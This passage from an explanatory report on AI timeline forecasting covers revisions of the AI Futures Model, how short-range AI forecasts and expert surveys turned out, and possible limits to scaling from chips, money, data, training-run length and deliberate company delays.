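The same group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require, then calculates when that compute will be available. The next stage depends on research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. The model runs many simulations with different settings, some based on data and others on what the group calls intuitive guesses.

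With the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the authors, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year delay as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year |
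| New estimates of other settings, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The two-year item partly corrects an error. The old model had effectively set k₂ to zero in the growth formula above, so doubling research would have permanently doubled the rate of progress. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before full automation. Most of the five years came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

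The new model's forecasts were still very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, it predicted an automated coder in 2029, or in 2034 if each doubling took the same amount of time. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected that changing only how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler model with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032.

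Lifland did not fully trust the model's output either, and moved its median date for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. The adjusted forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

The dates then began to move earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group now assumed that horizons doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5, and Kokotajlo lowered the required task length from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about seven months.

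Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to set the threshold. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the amount above 1 doubles every six months, that amount grows from 0.5 to 4 in 18 months, for an uplift of 5.

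The other is the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1× a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, by the end of 2031. The group notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, so the extrapolation is weak evidence for a date.

### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's own contribution at 1.7×. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by then.

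The group responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7× estimate. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, this would leave fewer than 400. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring runs to match an estimate of 1.2× for May 2026 gave later dates, because it ruled out many of the fastest-growing runs.

They compared this with several simpler extrapolations. A straight line through recent gains in research taste reaches the same milestone in July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty in the settings is treated. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated point to late 2027, and its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028. All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give TED-AI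 a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Several of these methods depend on the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3× to 3×. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the public version. Filtering the simulations also assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong, but Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it had missed the speed-up.

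Others shortened their forecasts by less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI lag behind both METR's trend and the AI 2027 curve.

### Comparing the models

| Model | Milestone | Threshold | Growth assumption | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Transformative AI | Weighted range around 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | Compute and efficiency follow set trends | 2050 |
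| Davidson's model (2023) | AGI | Brain-based, as in 2020 | AI increasingly does the research | 2040 or 2043 |
| AI 2027 time-horizon model (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | Length of task | Doublings get shorter | January 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings (December 2025) | Superhuman coder | Effective compute, estimated from task length | Doublings need less and less extra compute, but research gets harder | December 2031 |
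| Kwa's model (February 2026) | 99% of AI research automated | Share of research | Simplified from the AI Futures Model | about 2032 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | Research taste | Must match a 1.7× speed-up from AI | February 2027 |

The AI Futures Model's two median dates are almost five years apart, and the more recent forecast gives the earlier date even though its milestone is more demanding. Sarma and colleagues warn that influential models like these lack independent validation, and that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to measure their accuracy. For now, the best available checks are on inputs and intermediate predictions. For instance, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later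 raised to about 75%.

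## How forecasts made during the decade turned out

The models in the previous section mostly predict events that have not happened yet, but many shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated AI's benchmark scores. In a large survey that asked for predictions about 2025, the median forecasts were close for most benchmarks, but the median forecast for AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure.

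### How to grade a forecast

A forecast can be graded only if it has resolution criteria, which are rules that fix what counts as the outcome and on what date. A forecast of the highest score on the MATH benchmark on June 30, 2022, without a calculator, has such criteria, unlike "AI will soon be good at mathematics."

A forecast's error can be measured in score or in time. Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 60% on a test by the end of the year, and the score rises steadily from 20% at the start of January to 80% at the end of December. The forecast is 20 points too low. It is also four months late, because the score passes 60% after eight months. Errors in time are easier to compare across different measures, such as a test score and a sum of money.

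Calibration measures whether forecasters are as uncertain as they should be. If a forecaster gives many 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the true value. If far fewer do, the forecaster was overconfident, and if far more do, the intervals were too wide. Assessing calibration requires many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses.

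### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the median year by which the researchers thought HLMI had a 50% chance of existing. The medians come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round, and the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

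| Survey | Respondents | Median year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed in the first six years, then moved 17 years earlier in about two and a half years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so new wording can't explain the change. A likely cause is ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. HLMI does not exist yet, so the revisions show only that researchers now think the previous forecasts were too late.

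The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey. In the 2024 survey, the median forecast for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job, and Portfolio reports that the reason for the gap is unclear. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to both wordings and changed the statistical method, which gave a median of 2073 instead of the widely reported 2047.

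At least one of the shorter-range forecasts has already proved far too late. Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, 28 years before that date. Todd did little better, giving such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

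Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied. The survey probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts sampled researchers from venues where those companies now publish less.

### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The best score at the time on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was 6.9%.

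Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. They had predicted 57.1% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video-recognition test, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

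The forecasters had expected scores of just over 50% on MATH in 2025, about three years after a model reached that level. But how accurate the forecast looked depended heavily on the deadline. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was still around 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

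Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which may have made them look more overconfident than they were. But this limit does not fully explain their error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 without it. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then, and Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

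Forecasts for June 2023 were better. Steinhardt registered personal predictions in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of the predicted distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where the score was 69.6%, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had also listed likely sources of improvement, and most of them came about. The list omitted that larger models usually train on more text as well.

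### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record of predicting other events). Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

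| Outcome | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A general improvement in language models raises all four outcomes, so the four forecasting errors are not independent. The participants overestimated direct air capture and did not underestimate technology in general. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and it removed 0.01 million.

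Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasts of AI benchmarks.

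### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers for forecasts about the end of 2025. It received responses from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 (Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the actual outcomes.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
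|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
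| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The second figures for SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath come from o3, which OpenAI announced halfway through the survey. The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast is partly luck. Respondents who answered before the announcement guessed well below the eventual result, those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat above it, and the two errors cancelled out.

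The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents wrote that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. Cybench scores and revenue both reached their forecast levels about five months early, although the revenue miss looks much larger. If the Cybench score rose steadily during 2025, it passed the forecast of 62% around the end of July. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, and the actual figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If revenue grew exponentially at a steady rate from there to $30.4 billion, it passed the forecast of $16 billion at about the same time.

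Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. These contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-Bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Across all 906 intervals on the seven questions, the figure was 77%, close to the intended 80%. But everyone who answered a given question was predicting the same outcome, so the intervals amount to only seven tests.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little evidence about which group's timeline is right. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was likewise almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk.

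### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario they had helped write by estimating, for each prediction, the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario's. Their overall estimate was about 65%, meaning that progress the scenario fits into 13 months took 20. A plain average over the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of the predictions concern compute, which they considered less informative than measures of capability. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including that agents would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice. An exception was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and they estimated at no more than two.

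By late 2026, how closely events matched the scenario depended on the measure. Todd notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is right.

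### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, published forecasts for December 31, 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ECI | 154 | 169 | not given | 162.5 (model released in June) |
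| Longest 50% time horizon from METR | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | at least 16 hours (spring) |
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

The ECI forecast is plausible. The record was 162.5 in June, and at the recent rate of 14 points a year it would reach 169 around the end of November. That record predates the models released in November. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so small differences mean little. For example, the model that set Cotra's starting value of 154 now scores 153.1.

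The time horizon forecast may be impossible to grade properly, because 24 hours is beyond the reliable range of METR's spring tasks and, as Cotra had expected, its newer tasks measure a somewhat different quantity. The revenue forecast will almost certainly be too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone needed to grow by only 10% between July and December to reach $110 billion.

Other forecasts for 2026 failed much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In an earlier round, covered in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of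 AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that round closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

### Which way the errors lean

Most of these errors were underestimates of progress, as were many of the guesses about Go before 2016. Todd compared forecasts from the past 18 months with the results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these executives predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months.

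The forecasts' tendency to be too low is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent errors would be. Many of the forecasts failed to anticipate the same few developments, above all the arrival of reasoning models. Forecasts for new benchmarks also have much more room to be too low than too high, because scores start low. When the record on a test is 7%, a forecast of 13% can be at most six points too high, because records do not fall, but it can be up to 87 points too low.

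Extrapolating trends worked well when the pace was steady and poorly when it changed. Forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate for MATH because the benchmark was new. For AI revenue in 2025, many respondents extrapolated growth by a factor of two to three a year, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Todd's forecasts in early 2025 were often halfway between the older, slower trend in capabilities and the faster trend since 2024, which continued.

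Extrapolation can also overshoot, as it did with OpenAI's 2018 compute trend and some forecasts made just after o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI's reviewer thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, which was nearly twice the actual score.

### Which forecasts people grade

The opposite impression, that AI predictions are mostly hype, comes partly from a different sample, the most famous predictions. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five and counted four as failures, including Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People remember predictions that were bold or failed spectacularly, so a list of famous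 ones is weak evidence of typical accuracy.

Forecasting contests avoid this problem by fixing the questions in advance, but their participants choose whether to take part. Half of the respondents to the survey about 2025 expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. Steinhardt suspects that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than those who only give an opinion in conversation.

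The questions are not a random sample either. Contests need measures with a clear score, and AI companies work to raise those scores. Several respondents expected fast progress on SWE-Bench Verified because Anthropic often puts it first when announcing a model. Far fewer forecasts have been tested on work that no benchmark covers, such as managing a project or judging which research idea is worth pursuing.

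## Whether the trend can continue: limits and missing ingredients

Forecasts that extrapolate from past progress assume that developers will keep increasing compute, data and spending, that these inputs will keep improving models, and that the improvements will reach the tasks people care about. Limits on money and chip production could slow the growth of compute before 2030. Predictions that returns to compute were about to level off have so far been premature, but several prominent researchers think current systems lack something that more compute alone will not supply.

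### The argument for continuation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually do better than building human knowledge into programs. Researchers had first tried the latter in chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition, and in each field the general methods overtook it. Sutton expected this to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper, but the essay gives no dates.

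In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of this size could produce AI capable of an AI researcher's work by 2027. The argument relied on growth in effective compute, which was rising about tenfold a year because compute and algorithmic efficiency were each rising about threefold. It also relied on "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it time to reason before answering. Reasoning models, which work this way, appeared within months. The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak point, because no scale shows that the step from student to researcher is as large as the step from preschooler to student.

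Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, makes the most detailed case that the trend can continue. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest at the time of writing. Epoch AI assumes by default that each trend will continue, then looks for reasons it might not. It finds no obstacle that would clearly stop growth before 2030, and considers investment the main uncertainty.

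Epoch AI did not forecast when AI will match people at every cognitive task, partly because models had not yet begun to improve at some tasks. It gave the example of proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help, which it thought plausible before 2030. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026, so in this case a forecast based on existing benchmarks was, if anything, too cautious.

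### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The world total tripled that year, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the chips in operation, so for now they can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share after t years is:

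share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, the two companies can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It expects growth in compute to slow rather than stop suddenly, because constant spending would still add chips every year and the chips would improve.

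Financing was already under strain in 2026, when capital spending consumed most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. But investors had not withdrawn. Anthropic raised $81 billion that month in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

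Power is a smaller obstacle than money, at least until 2030. The power used by the largest training runs has grown 2.1× a year, and Epoch AI projects that a single run in 2030 will need about 10 gigawatts. Only the largest power plants generate that much. Developers can reduce the problem by spreading a run over several data centres, as Google did for an early Gemini model, or by building their own gas or solar plants. Epoch AI says that runs of more than a few gigawatts may still be too hard to organise by then.

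### The longest useful training run

Compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that this should stop at about nine months. A run that starts earlier has more time, but it uses older chips and methods. If a developer wants to finish on a certain date, the effective compute of a run lasting L years is proportional to:

L × e⁻ᵍᴸ

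Here g is the rate at which chips and methods improve. Epoch AI assumes that methods become 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4. The expression is largest when the run length L is 1/g, or 8.6 months. An 18-month run would deliver 30% less effective compute because it would have to start earlier, with older chips and methods.

If training runs keep lengthening at the rate they have since 2020, they would reach this limit on their duration around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If total compute is growing 5× a year when runs stop getting longer, its growth would fall to about 3.6× a year unless developers add chips faster. Runs may have stopped getting longer before reaching the limit, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that the longest runs had settled at about two months.

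### The supply of text

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from late 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and training sets have grown 2.7× a year. At that rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens after three years, in late 2027. It would reach the low estimate in late 2026 and the high estimate in early 2029.

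Compute could keep growing even if new text runs out. Images, video and audio might increase the supply of data tenfold or more, but nobody knows how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Models can also write their own training material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of generated tokens. Generating training material works best where a program can check the answers, so a shortage of text would probably slow progress more in essay writing than in mathematics.

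### Deliberate delays

Companies can also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he said Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). He called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

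A six-week delay to training would probably delay capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is smaller because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods when training starts.

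A waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own AI research would have more effect. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggested that a law could require 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

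These medians depend on the rule applying throughout the period of rapid progress, and the forecast dates from the same model have moved by years. A delay by one company also does little to slow its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that all the leading companies needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

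### How slower compute growth would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute as well. Slower growth in compute therefore hurts twice, and in the long run:

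growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The number ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and λ/β is the percentage by which efficiency rises when compute for experiments rises by 1%. The estimates are about 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, so ε(1 + λ/β) is about 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.88. If growth in compute slowed from 4× to 2× a year, compute would take twice as long to double, and so would the time horizon, for example 14 months instead of 7.

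Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on the unchanged trend. Longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

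One test of the relationship compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the line flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

The study started from a seven-month doubling time, and progress since then has been faster. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Going from 16 hours to a 167-hour working month takes 3.4 doublings. At four months each, that is about 14 months, so models would reach the milestone in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would matter more for tasks that take people a year or longer. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't make up for scarce compute. If they could, the delays would be shorter.

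### Why early data cannot reveal an S-curve

No quantity can grow exponentially forever. Many follow an S-curve instead, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. In an epidemic, for example, cases multiply until few people are left to infect. The two curves have these formulas:

exponential: y = K × eʳ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵐ⁾
S-curve: y = K / (1 + e⁻ʳ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵐ⁾)

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the time when the S-curve reaches half its ceiling. The curve's absolute growth starts to slow at this midpoint, which is its inflection point. When the S-curve is at a share s of its ceiling, the exponential is 1 / (1 − s) times as high.

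| S-curve's share of its ceiling | Exponential divided by S-curve | Months since the 10% mark, if the exponential doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | −14 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 |

When an S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it differs from an exponential by only about a tenth. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to detect such a small difference. Two years later, the exponential would be ten times as high as the S-curve. Early data are therefore almost useless for locating the ceiling, and a forecaster needs some other reason to expect one.

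### A plateau predicted in early 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, already eight months in the past. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible, but said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

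Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, so missing a three-hour horizon by 30 minutes counts 900 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by one minute. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

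The S-curve soon proved too low. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 137 minutes. That would put the ceiling at about 4.6 hours at most, or about 7 hours using the longer horizon GPT-5 got on METR's revised tasks. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon starts at 8.5 hours, above both limits.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. The model puts the inflection point for basic abilities in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. In this view, exponential progress comes from a series of technologies, each of which improves rapidly as the previous one levels off, and it ends if no new technology arrives.

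As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR's original chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it cannot show whether reasoning began to level off in June. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against a leveling off. The second model's estimates were probably too low as well, because they closely followed METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026. Extending GPT-5's time horizon at that rate gives 7 hours for July, or 11 hours on the revised tasks, but METR's estimate for the spring was already at least 16 hours.

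In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replied that every exponential ends eventually, but rarely at the moment someone happens to analyse it. Forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and it kept growing. For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted t years has this chance of lasting another r:

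chance = t / (t + r)

Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, so Lindy's law gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander counts from the last time a trend changed shape, and the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Counting from then, the faster pace has an even chance of ending in just over two years or less. Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone who expects a plateau without giving a reason, but it is a poor substitute for estimates of how many chips and how much money will be available.

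### Sutskever on the end of pre-training

Some researchers accept that compute will grow but still expect progress to stall without a new ingredient. Needing one does not necessarily mean a slowdown, because the field has already found several since 2012, such as the transformer and reinforcement learning on language models. Researchers disagree about what is missing now and whether current methods can supply it.

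According to CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters in late 2024 that the gains from scaling pre-training had plateaued. In a talk that December, he said that pre-training as we know it will end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from. He expected agents, synthetic data and more compute used when answering to take over.

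Much of this came true. Reinforcement learning and written reasoning produced most of the visible gains of the next two years. Whether there was a plateau is less clear. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning from February 2025, scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on a test of advanced science questions, which Epoch AI judged roughly in line with its extra compute. Pre-training has not ended either, since it is the stage Anthropic postponed in November 2026.

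### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton argued that a system trained on human text cannot go far beyond what people already know. They want agents that act over months or years, learn continually from the results, and receive rewards based on real outcomes, such as a change in a patient's health, rather than on a person's opinion of their answers. One of their examples, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. Sutton's position shows that *The Bitter Lesson* is not a defence of language models as such, because text is itself a form of human knowledge.

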